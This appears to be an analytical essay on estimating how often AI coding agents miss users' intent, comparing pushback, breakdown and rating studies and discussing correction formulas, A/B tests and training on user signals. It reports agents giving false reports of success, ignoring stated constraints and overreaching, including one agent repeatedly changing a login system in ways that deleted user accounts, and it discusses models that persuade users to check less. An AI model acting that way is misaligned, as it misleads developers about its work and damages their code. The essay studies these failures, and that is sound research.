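The September oversight figures cover only Claude Code. Users pushed back after 45.7% of prompts and interrupted in 4.5%. The two categories don't overlap, so they total 50.2%.

The pushback rate varied a good deal with the kind of work. Baumann and colleagues grouped prompts into 20 topics, and two of them, user interface work and debugging version-control metadata, had pushback rates of 74%. The rate for version-control metadata may reflect the habits of a single team, because 61% of the prompts on that topic came from Entire.io's own repository. Interfaces are hard to describe and easy to check by eye, so their high rate could mean that agents make more mistakes on them or that users notice more of the mistakes.

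A pushback rate of 46% doesn't mean that agents fail on 46% of tasks, partly because users often object to the same mistake more than once. In one session, the agent kept modifying the wrong animation setting despite the user's corrections, and each correction counted as pushback. Many of the messages may also be requests for small adjustments. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), the instructions for a simulated user set similar rates: no pushback about 55% of the time, a correction 30% of the time and a failure report 7% of the time. The instructions describe a typical correction as a response to work that is mostly right but misses a detail.

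### Sorting 16,118 breakdowns

Tang and colleagues counted breakdowns, which they call episodes, instead of messages. For the 20,574 sessions in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, they had GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole, because an objection in turn 8 may make sense only in light of an instruction in turn 3. The model described each episode and quoted the supporting turns. They told it to prefer precision to recall by leaving out doubtful episodes, even at the risk of missing real ones.

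The first pass produced 29,896 episodes. The researchers inspected 100 of them and found two common kinds of error. The model sometimes flagged behaviour that the developer hadn't objected to, such as an agent making a change without asking first. It also flagged failures that the log couldn't confirm. Many chat logs omit file edits, for example, so a missing edit doesn't prove that the agent failed to make one.

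They therefore ran a second pass, in which GPT-5.4 checked only whether the quotations supported each claim. It kept 16,118 episodes, or 53.9%. In 36% of the rejected episodes, the claim was that an agent hadn't carried out an action, but the action may have taken place outside the chat. In another 20%, the claim was that the agent had misread the developer's intention, although the developer hadn't corrected anything.

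Two experts then read 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% of them to be genuine (95% confidence interval 89% to 96%). They checked completeness on only 30 sessions, which scored an average of 1.77 out of 2. When the researchers removed the filter's definitions of invalid claims, the share of episodes it kept rose from 56% to 74%. But 27 of the 30 extra episodes they read were false, so the stricter wording seems justified.

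GPT-5.4 also labelled what went wrong in each episode. An episode can have several labels, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| What went wrong | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint violation | 38.3% | The agent keeps asking for confirmation after the developer told it not to |
| Misread intent | 27.0% | The developer wants page navigation and gets infinite scroll |
| Inaccurate self-report | 22.6% | The agent says a feature is complete, and the developer gets a database error on trying it |
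| Faulty implementation | 17.8% | A new test expects the wrong year and fails |
| Wrong diagnosis | 11.6% | The agent blames an old cache for errors in the current code |
| Overreach | 10.2% | The developer asks a question about a slide and the agent changes the file |
| Execution error | 2.9% | The agent uses a command that doesn't work in the developer's terminal |

"Misread intent" here covers only requests that left some room for interpretation and that the agent misinterpreted. Missed intent is broader because it also includes broken constraints.

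In 44% of the misread-intent episodes, the request left out something important, such as how a feature should behave or how much the agent should change. These episodes make up about 12% of the total (0.27 × 0.44). Clarifying questions could have prevented many of them, but would help less in the 38% of episodes in which the developer had already stated the constraint. The 44% is approximate because it is hard to identify causes from a log. Two human annotators gave the same cause for only 65% of a sample, and the model matched their agreed answer for 72%.

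The slide episode shows that an agent can misread a clearly worded request. A developer asked why one slide was in landscape format. The agent took the question as a complaint and changed the document to 4:3, which it described as portrait. In the next message, the developer explained that the whole presentation should be 16:9 landscape. The episode received two labels, overreach and misread intent.

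In 90.5% of breakdown episodes, the developer lost only time or trust. The damage was hard to reverse in 11 episodes, including one in which an agent repeatedly changed a login system in ways that deleted or risked deleting user accounts. The conversation showed a resolution in only 9.3% of episodes, and in 91% of those the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. The 91% figure is high partly because mistakes the agent repaired before anyone complained would usually not count as episodes.

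The shares also depend on which mistakes people complain about. Developers may fix a small bug in their editor without mentioning it, but they tend to send a message when the AI doesn't follow an instruction. Tang and colleagues therefore expect that they missed more of the faulty implementations than of the constraint violations.

### Why one count is nine times the other

In command-line sessions, Tang and colleagues found 5.1 episodes per 100 user turns. SWE-chat's September release has about 46 instances of pushback per 100 prompts, nine times as many. Most of Tang and colleagues' command-line sessions come from SWE-chat's April release, where pushback was 41%, still eight times their rate. Studying different people is therefore not the main reason for the difference.

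The studies count different things. Suppose the owner of the recipe site sends ten messages. After the agent builds infinite scroll, she writes "I wanted numbered pages". It adds a "load more" button, and she writes "no, numbered pages". It tries again, and she writes "still no page numbers". Once the page numbers appear, she asks for 30 recipes per page instead of the 20 she had originally requested. SWE-chat's judge would probably label all four messages as pushback, a rate of 40%. Tang and colleagues' method should record one episode, a rate of 10%, because the first three messages concern the same mistake and the fourth is a change of mind.

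Their definition of a breakdown is also stricter. Under the extractor's instructions, an episode must have materially impeded the developer's progress, a threshold SWE-chat doesn't have. A quick request to move a button may therefore not qualify.

The second pass kept 53.4% of the command-line episodes, so it cut the rate by a factor of nearly two, from about 9.6 per 100 turns (0.051 ÷ 0.534) to 5.1. The 41 in the April release is still about four times the 9.6. The different units and definitions could explain most of that gap, as they did in the recipe example. Some of it may come from errors by SWE-chat's less accurate judge and from sessions that only one of the studies includes.

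The estimated rate of misread intent varies just as widely. Tang and colleagues labeled 24.3% of their command-line episodes as misread intent. Applying this share to each count gives the following results.

| What the analyst counts | Per 100 turns | Estimated misread intent per 100 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes that passed the second check | 5.1 | 1.2 |
| Episodes before the second check | 9.6 | 2.3 |
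| Pushback in SWE-chat, April release | 41 | 10.0 |
| Pushback in SWE-chat, September release | 45.7 | 11.1 |

The last three rows assume that misread intent makes up the same share of the larger counts as of the carefully checked one. Its share is probably lower in the pushback data, which include cases where users changed their minds or new information became available. Even so, two analysts could start with much the same sessions, and one could report that agents misread their users once in 80 turns while the other reports once in 10.

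Pushback per turn measures how much correcting users have to do, while episodes per turn measure how many separate things go wrong. If a new agent misreads requests as often as the old one but needs three corrections each time instead of one, pushback per turn will rise steeply and episodes per turn will hardly change. A team that records both could see that the agent had become worse at recovering from its mistakes but no worse at understanding requests.

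### Sessions that Meta's engineers disliked

Users can also rate an agent's work directly. In *Wink*, Nanda, Maddila and colleagues (2026) studied a coding agent that thousands of developers at Meta use in the VS Code editor. Developers can mark the agent's work with "Like" or "Dislike". The researchers read hundreds of disliked sessions and identified three types of problem. In specification drift, the agent doesn't follow instructions or makes changes that nobody requested. The other two are reasoning problems (mainly endless loops) and repeated failures to use tools correctly.

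They built language-model classifiers for the problems they had found, set a minimum precision of 80%, and ran the classifiers on almost 43,000 sessions sampled from ordinary use over five weeks. They didn't use the share of disliked sessions as a failure rate.

| Problem | Share of sessions |
|---|---|
| Did not follow instructions | 16.0% |
| Unrequested changes | 6.6% |
| Tool call failures | 14.0% |
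| Loops | 5.2% |
| At least one of these | 29.2% |

Sessions can have more than one problem, so specification drift affected between 16.0% and 22.6% of them. These figures can't be set beside a rate per turn, because a long session offers more chances for something to go wrong. However, Tang and colleagues published enough to estimate a rate per session. If one session in a repository contained an episode, the next did so 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% otherwise. If the overall share x stays steady from one session to the next, then

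x = 0.519x + 0.336(1 − x)

which gives x ≈ 41%. This is higher than at Meta, but it also includes faulty code and false reports of success.

A "Dislike" rating is clear evidence that the user was unhappy, without a judge having to infer it. But it doesn't give a reason, so researchers still have to read the session to learn whether the agent misunderstood the request or got stuck in a loop. Rating is also optional, and users who rate may differ from those who don't. Users push back in their next message because they need the agent to fix something, so pushback takes little extra effort and often includes the right answer. However, someone has to decide which messages count as pushback. Ratings are useful for discovering kinds of failure, but classified messages are better for counting them.

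A list built from ratings can still leave out important failures. False reports of success appear in 22.6% of Tang and colleagues' episodes, but Nanda and colleagues have no category for them. One possible reason is that a developer who rates the work as soon as the agent finishes may not yet know that its report was false. Nanda and colleagues may also have put such cases under another heading, and they note that their list covers only the most common problems.

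Meta's classifiers also don't need the user to object, so they can flag an unrequested change that the developer never noticed, which Tang and colleagues would leave out. But they can also flag a change that the developer was glad to have. Flags of that kind were a common reason for Tang and colleagues to reject episodes in their second pass.

Meta's experiments suggest that the flagged problems matter to users. The paper's system, Wink, runs the classifiers while the agent works and sends it corrective instructions that the user can't see. In one trial, this reduced the share of checks that found a problem from 18.6% to 15.1%, a relative drop of about 19%. In a separate 15-day A/B test, engineers intervened 4.2% less often per session when Wink was on. Interventions fell much less than detected problems did, probably because many have causes that Wink doesn't detect or can't correct. The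 instructions can also make an agent stop and ask the user what to do, which adds messages even when stopping is the right decision.

### Fewer breakdowns, but a different mix

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per user turn fell along a trend line of 0.000264 a day, or about 0.12 over the fifteen months. Command-line sessions, which have a much lower rate (0.051) than code-editor sessions (0.132), became more common during that time. But even a complete switch from editors to the command line would have lowered the combined rate by only 0.08 if neither rate had changed, so the rate probably also fell in at least one of the two settings. Tang and colleagues warn that they can't separate the effect of better models from that of changes in who uses agents and for what.

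Wrong diagnoses, overreach and faulty implementations also became a smaller share of episodes, while constraint violations and inaccurate self-reports became a larger one. The evidence is stronger for constraint violations, whose share rose clearly in both editor and command-line sessions. The share of inaccurate self-reports rose in both too, but neither rise was statistically significant on its own. Inaccurate self-reports are more common in command-line sessions (26.7% of episodes, compared with 20.4% in editors), so the growing number of those sessions may explain part of the overall increase.

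Constraint violations can become less frequent even as their share of episodes grows. If the total fell from 10 episodes per 100 turns to 5 while the share of constraint violations rose from 30% to 45%, users would see 2.25 violations per 100 turns instead of 3. Agents would be following constraints better than before, but improving faster at other things.

Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward correct code, which tests can check, more than following a developer's particular rules or reporting honestly, which are harder to measure. That is plausible, but newer models can still improve at following instructions. At Meta, the agent did not follow instructions in 18.7% of sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 13.2% with the later Claude Opus 4.5, although loops became more common. The comparison is fair only if engineers gave the two models similar work.

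SWE-chat's pushback rate shows no such decline and stayed fairly stable from January to September 2026. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since the periods they cover overlap by only four months and pushback includes many messages that aren't about breakdowns. Developers may also ask for more as agents improve and then correct finer details, so the pushback rate could stay steady despite progress.

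If false reports of success are becoming a larger part of the problem, pushback is becoming a less complete record of it, because developers who believe these reports have less reason to check the work.

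## From a signal rate to an estimate of missed intent

A medical screening test misses some people who have a disease and flags some who don't, so the share of positive tests differs from the share of people who are ill. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, called the share of positive tests "a bad estimate" of prevalence and gave a correction. A team can apply the same correction to interruptions, undos and pushback if it knows how often users react this way when the system misses their intent and how often they do so for other reasons.

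### The correction

Let m be the share of turns in which the system misses the user's intent. The sensitivity s is the probability that a missed intent produces the signal, and the false-signal rate f is the probability that the signal appears although the intent was not missed. The signal rate q is then

q = m·s + (1 − m)·f

Subtracting f from both sides gives q − f = m(s − f), so

m = (q − f) ÷ (s − f)

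Suppose an agent misses the user's intent in 100 of 1,000 turns, and users object to half of the misses and in 3% of the other 900 turns. The log contains 50 + 27 = 77 objections, a signal rate of 7.7%. The formula recovers the true rate, since (0.077 − 0.03) ÷ (0.5 − 0.03) = 0.10. The raw rate is fairly close to 10% only because the 27 false signals offset some of the 50 silent misses.

The estimate depends heavily on s and f. For a signal rate of 5%, the formula gives:

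| Sensitivity (s) | Missed intent if f = 0 | Missed intent if f = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 8% | 5% |
| 0.12 | 42% | 30% |

The same log is therefore consistent with a system that misses intent on one turn in twenty or on two in five. If f were 5%, the estimate would be zero at any sensitivity, because false signals alone would account for the whole signal rate. The two values of s in the table come from a study of chatbot users, described below, in which the most and least skilled users differed by this much.

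The difference s − f, known as Youden's J, also determines how much errors in the inputs change the estimate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when J is small. With f at 0.02, an error of one percentage point in q shifts the estimate by 1.8 points if s is 0.59 and by 10 points if s is 0.12. If s equals f, the signal is equally common after successes and misses, so it contains no information about m.

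A low signal rate is weak evidence that misses are rare when sensitivity is low. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an LLM judge that checked transaction agents in production and caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. In one batch it flagged nothing, so no reweighting could recover the true failure rate. For example, if 100 turns produce no signal, the true signal rate could still be as high as about 3% (the 95% upper confidence limit). With a sensitivity of 0.2 and no false signals, up to 15% of turns could be misses.

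The paper also points out that it is easy to combine rates measured in different units when working with product logs. Its sensitivity of 0.2 is measured over patterns of failure, while the judge flags turns, so combining them gives only a rough illustration. Similarly, a sensitivity measured per conversation shouldn't be combined with a rate of interruptions per turn. A user who lets nine misses pass and objects to the tenth has reacted in 100% of her failed conversations but to only 10% of the misses.

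### How many failures draw a reaction?

The largest public source of evidence on s is the WildChat study by Potts and Sudhof, in which Claude Opus 4.6 found at least one failure in 62,557 of 100,000 conversations.

| Type of failure | Conversations | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Silent: no overt reaction | 49,368 | 79% |
| Visible: the user reacted | 7,632 | 12% |
| Mixed: the user reacted to some problems but not others | 5,557 | 9% |

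Users therefore reacted in 12% of the failed conversations, or 21% if the mixed ones count. But 63% of all the conversations contain only one user message. Among those with more than one, the share of failures that drew no reaction falls to 50%, which is a better guide for products whose users normally stay and keep working.

Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, which Potts and Sudhof attribute to expert users who can check the answers and tend to challenge them. Sensitivity is therefore probably higher for coding agents than for chatbots in general, though these figures don't give a value for Claude Code. Creative writing and interface design were associated with what they call the silent mismatch, where the AI pursues a different goal from the user's but the answer is plausible enough that neither side remarks on it. The recipe site's infinite scroll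 would have been a silent mismatch if the owner had never opened the page.

The study's main weakness is that a model, not the user, determined what the user had wanted. Three models first tagged each conversation with 63 possible signals, such as "user corrects AI" or "intent missed". Opus 4.6 then inferred the type of failure from a report of these tags, without rereading the conversation. GPT-5.4, given the same report, agreed with Opus 4.6 on 94% of conversations. When the two models worked from the conversations alone, they agreed on 86%. Agreement was higher with the report partly because both models used the same one. On the "intent missed" tag, the models agreed on 86% of cases, with a kappa of only 0.55.

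The labels also depend on the reactions whose sensitivity they are meant to measure. Thirteen of the tags describe the user's behaviour, including frustration and repeated requests. A mediocre answer is more likely to count as a failure if the user complains than if the user says nothing, which makes s look higher than it is. The model may also label as a failure an answer that suited the user, which would make s look lower. The study doesn't estimate f, because it defines a visible failure as one the user reacted to and doesn't look for reactions to successes.

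WildChat's answers come from old models, so Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models (GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6) answer the prompts from 2,000 single-message conversations. The share of answers with a failure fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures were still silent. The fall is good evidence that m has dropped for prompts like these, although Opus 4.6 graded its own answers. No user saw the new answers, so nobody could have objected to them, and the silence isn't evidence about s.

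The 41.7% failure rate is hard to reconcile with the main study. If single-message conversations can't contain a visible reaction, all 13,189 visible and mixed failures must come from longer conversations. Those failures are half of all failures in the longer conversations, which therefore contain about 26,400. That leaves about 36,200 failures among some 63,000 single-message conversations, or 57%. The 15-point gap between 41.7% and 57% is too large to be chance in a sample of 2,000, so the failure rate may depend on how the researchers sampled or labelled the conversations.

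Some tags relevant to intent changed between the original answers and those of Sonnet 4.6. Silent assumptions fell from 15.8% of conversations to 10.0%, while answers that delivered more than the user had asked for rose from 17.2% to 27.9%. The models that assigned the tags agreed on each little more than they would by chance (kappas of 0.20 and 0.10), so these changes are only suggestive.

### A thirteenfold gap between users

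The correction is complicated because s varies between users of the same product. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, sampled about 1,000 English conversations a month from a larger version of WildChat, covering May 2023 to July 2025. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate how skilfully the user worked with the AI in each conversation, on a four-level scale, and then labelled failures with the same method as before.

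| | Least fluent users | Most fluent users |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a failure | 24% | 64% |
| Share of those failures that are visible | 12% | 59% |
| Conversations with a visible failure (first row × second row) | 2.9% | 37.8% |
| Average complexity of the task, from 1 to 5 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

The labelled failure rate is 2.7 times as high for the most fluent users as for the least fluent, but a team that counted only visible failures would put the ratio at about 13 (37.8 ÷ 2.9). The difference comes from sensitivity, which is almost five times as high for the most fluent users (2.7 × 4.9 ≈ 13).

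Correcting both groups with one average sensitivity doesn't help. If the team used 0.12, the share of visible failures in the March study, it would get the right failure rate for the least fluent users but 315% for the most fluent. The team would notice that 315% is impossible, but if the groups differed less, the formula would give plausible numbers that were still wrong.

Fluent users seem to fail more because they bring harder tasks. In a statistical model that held task complexity and the number of turns constant, greater fluency was associated with more success. In a similar model for visibility, reactions were more likely with greater fluency and more turns, but less likely with more complex tasks. Harder tasks may therefore produce more misses and make each one less likely to show in the log.

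Part of the link between fluency and visible failures, and so part of the difference between 12% and 59%, comes from how the model rated fluency. It treated behaviours such as refining the answer over several turns as signs of fluency, and passive acceptance as a sign of low skill. A user who objects to an answer is therefore more likely to be rated fluent for that conversation. The ratings also describe single conversations by anonymous users, so the same person could be rated fluent in one and a novice in another. The study shows that sensitivity can vary several-fold between identifiable groups, but not how much any one person's reactions change as she learns.

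Potts and Sudhof excluded 22% of the conversations from their main analysis because they shifted the distribution of user skill and complexity so much. Of these, 4,335 were built on a viral recipe for writing image prompts, and 1,654 apparently came from one chatbot in a gaming group.

### Changes that affect several terms at once

Teams usually want to compare signal rates over time, but m, s and f tend to change together. The table lists the likely directions of these changes. The entries for experience and task difficulty draw on the fluency study, while most of those for changed minds and deadlines are informed guesses.

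| What changes | Missed intent (m) | Sensitivity (s) | False signals (f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users gain experience | May rise, because they attempt harder tasks | Rises, because they check and correct more | May rise, because they refine good work too |
| A better model attracts harder tasks | May rise or fall | Falls, because misses are harder to spot | May rise, because users explore more |
| Users change their minds more often | Stays the same | Stays the same | Rises |
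| A deadline approaches | May rise, because requests get shorter | Falls, because users check less | Falls, because they polish less |
| Users trust the system more | Stays the same at first | Falls, because they check less | May fall |

Users' experience alone could change a signal substantially. If an agent missed the intent in 15% of turns for everyone and f were zero, a rise in sensitivity from 0.33 to 0.60 would lift interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns, the difference Anthropic reported between new and experienced users of Claude Code.

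Harder tasks can produce stranger results. Suppose users object to 50% of misses on easy tasks and 30% on hard ones, and never object when the system did what they meant.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Misses on easy tasks | 10% | 6% |
| Misses on hard tasks | 30% | 20% |
| Share of tasks that are hard | 20% | 70% |
| Missed intent overall | 14.0% | 15.8% |
| Signal rate | 5.8% | 5.1% |

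The new model is better at both kinds of task, but users get more misses because they now attempt harder work. The signal rate falls because more of those misses escape notice. A manager who reads the falling signal as proof of a better model happens to be right, but she would be wrong to infer that users get something they didn't mean less often. Splitting the log by difficulty would show both the model's improvement and the rise in misses. Someone still has to judge how hard each task was, preferably from the request alone, since a rating based on the whole session would partly depend on how badly it went.

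In this scheme, users changing their minds affects only f, but f applies to every turn that went well, which is usually many turns. If m is 10% and s is 0.4, true signals appear in 4% of turns. A rise in f from 2% to 6% adds 3.6 points, which nearly doubles the part of the signal rate that a team might read as failure. Such a rise could happen in an ordinary week when designers try out several versions of a page.

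### What clicks and silence meant in web search

Search engine developers faced these problems two decades earlier, because the evidence of quality that was easiest to collect was whether people clicked on a result. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2007) extended a 2005 study in which students answered ten questions with Google while a camera tracked their eyes. Separate judges ranked the results by relevance. For some students, the researchers secretly swapped the top two results or reversed the order of the whole page.

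The students looked at the top two results about equally often but clicked much more on the first. With the top two swapped, there were 17 cases in which the judges preferred the second result and the student clicked on only one of the pair. In ten of these, the student chose the first. When the judges preferred the first result, students chose it 15 times out of 16. Joachims and colleagues called this a trust bias, since people seemed to rely on Google's ranking as well as on what they had read. Students also clicked on less relevant results when the results overall were worse, so the meaning of a click depended on the alternatives.

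Both biases make a click unreliable evidence that a result is relevant. Comparing results worked better. If someone skipped the second result and clicked on the third, the researchers inferred that she preferred the third to the second. These inferences agreed with the judges' preferences 80.8% of the time, while the judges agreed with each other 89.5% of the time. The comparison works because the same person made both decisions, on the same page, with the same level of trust. An AI product could collect similar evidence by occasionally showing two plans in random order and recording which one the user chooses. This would show which plan was closer to what she meant, although both might still be wrong.

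The absence of clicks was as ambiguous as clicks. Search companies had treated an abandoned query, with no click and no further search, as a sign of failure. *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search* (Li, Huffman and Tokuda, 2009) proposed that people sometimes leave because the results page has already answered them, as when they look up the weather. The researchers examined 3,600 abandoned Google queries from the United States, Japan and China and judged whether an ideal results page could have met the need. The share of queries for which it could or might have ranged from 19% on Japanese PCs to 55% on American phones.

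These are upper bounds, because the pages people saw were not ideal. When Li and colleagues checked those pages, they judged that the pages had clearly or possibly answered 56% of the promising queries on PCs and 70% on phones. They had no access to the searchers, so they had to guess what each one wanted. Such guesses can be wrong, as one of the researchers later showed with a search of his own. While watching a basketball game, he searched for "iupui" to find out which university the letters stood for, read the name on the results page and put his phone away. The researchers would have classified his query as an attempt to reach the university's website, and therefore as a bad abandonment.

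The same difficulty arises when an LLM judge labels an abrupt ending in WildChat as a walkaway. If half of the 49,368 silent failures came from satisfied users, the failure rate m would drop from 63% to 38%, and the share of failures with some reaction, s, would rise from 21% to 35%.

*Leaving So Soon?* (2012) asked searchers why they had abandoned a query, in some cases as they did so. Satisfaction was a common reason, and one in five abandonments had nothing to do with satisfaction or dissatisfaction. These proportions won't apply to chatbots and agents, which differ from search pages, but the method can still be used, and a later part of this section applies it to coding agents.

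### What an A/B test cancels

An A/B test makes comparisons between versions fairer. Let version 0 miss the user's intent at rate m₀ and version 1 at rate m₁, and suppose that s and f are the same for both. Then

q₀ = f + m₀(s − f)

q₁ = f + m₁(s − f)

and subtracting one from the other gives

q₁ − q₀ = (m₁ − m₀)(s − f)

The false-signal rate no longer appears as a separate term. If users are more likely to react to a miss than to a success, s − f is positive, and the version with the lower signal rate misses fewer intents. The team can conclude this without knowing the values of s and f.

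The size of the improvement is harder to determine. Suppose s is 0.40, f is 0.03 and a new version reduces missed intent from 20% to 16% of turns. The signal rate falls from 10.4% to 8.9%, so a four-point improvement appears as one and a half points. Since s − f can't exceed 1, the true change is always at least as large as the change in the signal rate, so the team has a lower bound without an audit. The signal rate also understates the relative improvement, falling 14% while missed intent falls 20%, because false signals make up part of the rate both before and after the change. Without false signals, the two relative changes would match.

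Random assignment balances the two groups, apart from chance, on experience, deadlines and how often people change their minds. But people still adapt to the version they get. Someone with the better agent may give it harder tasks after a few days, so that by the second week the groups are no longer doing the same work. Comparing only each person's first request after assignment avoids this but discards most of the data.

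A team can also run an experiment correctly but misread the signal. Kohavi (2012) describes a Bing experiment in which a bug gave users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by over 10%, which Bing would normally have counted as progress, but people were probably searching again for what they hadn't found. Prompts per user could similarly mislead the maker of a coding agent, since an agent that needs three corrections receives more prompts than one that gets the job right the first time.

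### A more persuasive model

The equation for A/B tests fails when the versions themselves change how people react. Suppose the new version misses more often but describes its work more convincingly, so users check it less:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Missed intent (m) | 20% | 24% |
| Sensitivity (s) | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| False-signal rate (f) | 3% | 3% |
| Signal rate (q) | 10.4% | 8.3% |

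Missed intents have risen by a fifth and the signal rate has fallen by a fifth. If f stays the same but sensitivity changes from s₀ to s₁, the difference between the versions is

q₁ − q₀ = (m₁ − m₀)(s₀ − f) + m₁(s₁ − s₀)

In this example, the extra misses add 1.5 points to the signal rate and the weaker reactions remove 3.6. A smaller drop in sensitivity, from 0.40 to 0.34, would be enough to hide the decline and make the two versions look the same.

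An agent can persuade a user that its work is right without lying. After building infinite scroll for the recipe site, an agent might report "Pagination is in place and all tests pass", or it might report "More recipes now load as visitors scroll down, so there are no page numbers". The second message lets the owner see the mistake at once, and she objects. If two agents misread her request equally often but reported their work in these two ways, their signal rates would differ, and the agent with the clearer reports would lose the A/B test.

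The size of this effect in practice is unclear. The trust bias among Google's users shows that presentation can influence choices even when people have read the alternatives, but a ranked list of links is very different from an agent's report on its own code. Inaccurate self-reports appear in more than a fifth of the breakdowns that developers complained about, and that figure covers only reports that developers did not believe for long.

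A company could test for the problem by having a single program write the closing summaries for both versions, based on the changes each agent made. If the gap in signal rates then shrinks or reverses, the original summaries were affecting how users reacted. The most direct check is to measure s separately for each version.

### Asking users about a random sample of turns

Measuring s and f requires a record of which turns missed the user's intent, including turns with no signal. The checks on pushback classifiers in SWE-chat measure only how well an LLM judge recognises an objection in a message, but s also depends on whether the user objected. If users object to half of all misses and the judge recognises 80% of those objections, the sensitivity of the logged signal is about 0.40.

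A product could choose turns at random and ask the user whether the agent did what she meant. Suppose 1,000 people answer, each about one turn:

| | Signal logged | No signal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user reports a miss | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| The user reports no miss | 17 | 833 | 850 |

Both estimates are proportions, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes for LLM judges. Sensitivity is 60 ÷ 150, or 40%, and the false-signal rate is 17 ÷ 850, or 2%.

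The audit also measures the rate of missed intent directly, at 15%, with a margin of about two points either way, so the team doesn't need the formula for the period the audit covers. The formula becomes useful afterwards, when the team has signals from millions of turns but no new answers. If the signal rate rises from 7.7% to 9.6% the next month, the estimate of m rises to (0.096 − 0.02) ÷ (0.40 − 0.02), or 20%. The range around this estimate is wider, at roughly 15% to 25%, mostly because s is estimated from only 150 reported misses. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a method for calculating such intervals and for allocating a limited number of labels to narrow them.

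Carrying the estimates forward assumes that s and f haven't changed. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) lists the same assumption as a limitation of a similar correction. It used an LLM judge to decide whether pairs of comments from different reviewers were similar. Against known answers, the judge found 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly flagged 3 of 94 others, and the paper applied these rates to 65,704 pairs. The assumption is fairly safe for a judge that does the same job throughout, but less safe for users, who learn, get tired and switch models, so a team should repeat the audit after each major release.

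*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also describes an alternative, PPI++, which starts from the audited rate and adjusts it by a fraction of the difference between the signal rates in the full log and in the audit. If the audit found 15% misses, and the signal rate was 7.7% in the audit and 8.5% in the full log, a fraction of 0.7 would give an estimate of 15 + 0.7 × 0.8, or about 15.6%. Because PPI++ doesn't divide by s − f, a weak signal can't distort the estimate much. But the audit has to cover the model under study, so a new version needs a new audit.

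Small audits can be worse than none. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to detect recommendations of items that weren't in a shop's or film site's catalogue. For the film data, the researchers had only three labelled examples of such items to estimate one of the judge's two error rates, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. A product with few misses would have similar trouble estimating s. If an agent misses the intent in 5% of turns and one user in ten answers the question, the company has to ask 20,000 times to collect 100 reported misses. Even then, a sensitivity estimate of 0.40 would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

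Asking users more often about turns with a signal makes better use of the questions, provided the team weights the answers by how common each kind of turn is. Suppose signals appear in 8% of turns, and users confirm a miss in 80% of those turns and report a miss in 10% of the rest. The overall miss rate is 0.08 × 0.80 + 0.92 × 0.10, or 15.6%. More than half of the misses come from turns without a signal, so an audit that covered only complaints and undos would overlook them.

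Every question also interrupts someone's work, and the people who answer may not be typical. If the true miss rate is 15% and users are twice as likely to answer after a miss, the audit's estimate will be 26%. Answers from the same person tend to be similar, so 1,000 answers from 50 people contain much less information than 1,000 from different people. The study of AI reviewers dealt with a similar problem by resampling whole papers to calculate its intervals. A product team could resample users, keeping each user's answers together.

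Asking the user as soon as the agent finishes may prompt her to check work she would otherwise have accepted, so the log no longer shows how she normally reacts. Waiting until her next message avoids this but misses the people who leave. The question shouldn't mention the signal either. In the study of recommenders, the labelling form displayed the judge's verdict, which the paper acknowledges would pull the human labels towards it. Asking "You undid this change. Did the agent misunderstand you?" has the same flaw.

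Users can't report a miss that they haven't noticed. Suppose the agent misses the intent in 15% of turns, users notice 60% of those misses, and the signal follows 40% of all misses, all of them noticed. The audit will find a miss rate of 9%. It will also put sensitivity at 0.40 ÷ 0.60, or 0.67, because the denominator excludes unnoticed misses. Putting these values into the formula returns 9% again, so the estimate matches the audit even though both leave out two-fifths of the misses.

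A product could find some of the missing ones by describing the result in plain words and asking about it. For example, the message "The recipe list now loads more recipes as visitors scroll. Is that what you meant?" would tell the recipe site's owner what she had received even if she had never opened the page. Some users would discover a preference they didn't have when they made the request, so a few of the new reports would reflect a change of mind rather than missed intent. An expert who read the original request and checked the result a week later could sort out some of these cases, but the expense would limit the check to perhaps a few hundred turns.

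## What happens when a signal becomes a target

The estimates in the previous section assume that nobody is trying to change the signal. This assumption fails when a company trains a model to attract fewer complaints, or judges its engineers by how many suggestions they accept. Doing what the user meant is one way to improve these numbers, but there are often easier ways. Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law. *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing*, from DORA, a Google research group that studies software teams, states it as "when a metric becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

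### How Cursor trains Composer on its users

Cursor first trained Tab, its completion model, on users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor then extended the method to Composer, the model behind its coding agent.

Each cycle starts in the editor, which records how users respond to the current version of the model. Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions, turns the responses into rewards, and adjusts the model's weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. It then checks the new version for significant regressions using its test suites, including CursorBench. If it finds none, it releases the new version to users, and the next cycle collects their responses.

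A cycle takes about five hours, which, as with Tab, lets the model learn from reactions to its current version. The short cycle also limits what the reward can include. Users typically respond within an hour of an edit, but an edit that someone deletes the next day may already have counted as a success.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test. The table shows the published changes and the results they would give from invented starting values.

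| Measure | Reported change | If relative | If absolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's edit persists in the codebase | +2.28% | 60% → 61.4% | 60% → 62.3% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% | 20% → 19.4% | 20% → 16.9% |
| Latency | −10.3% | 20 s → 17.9 s | Not possible |

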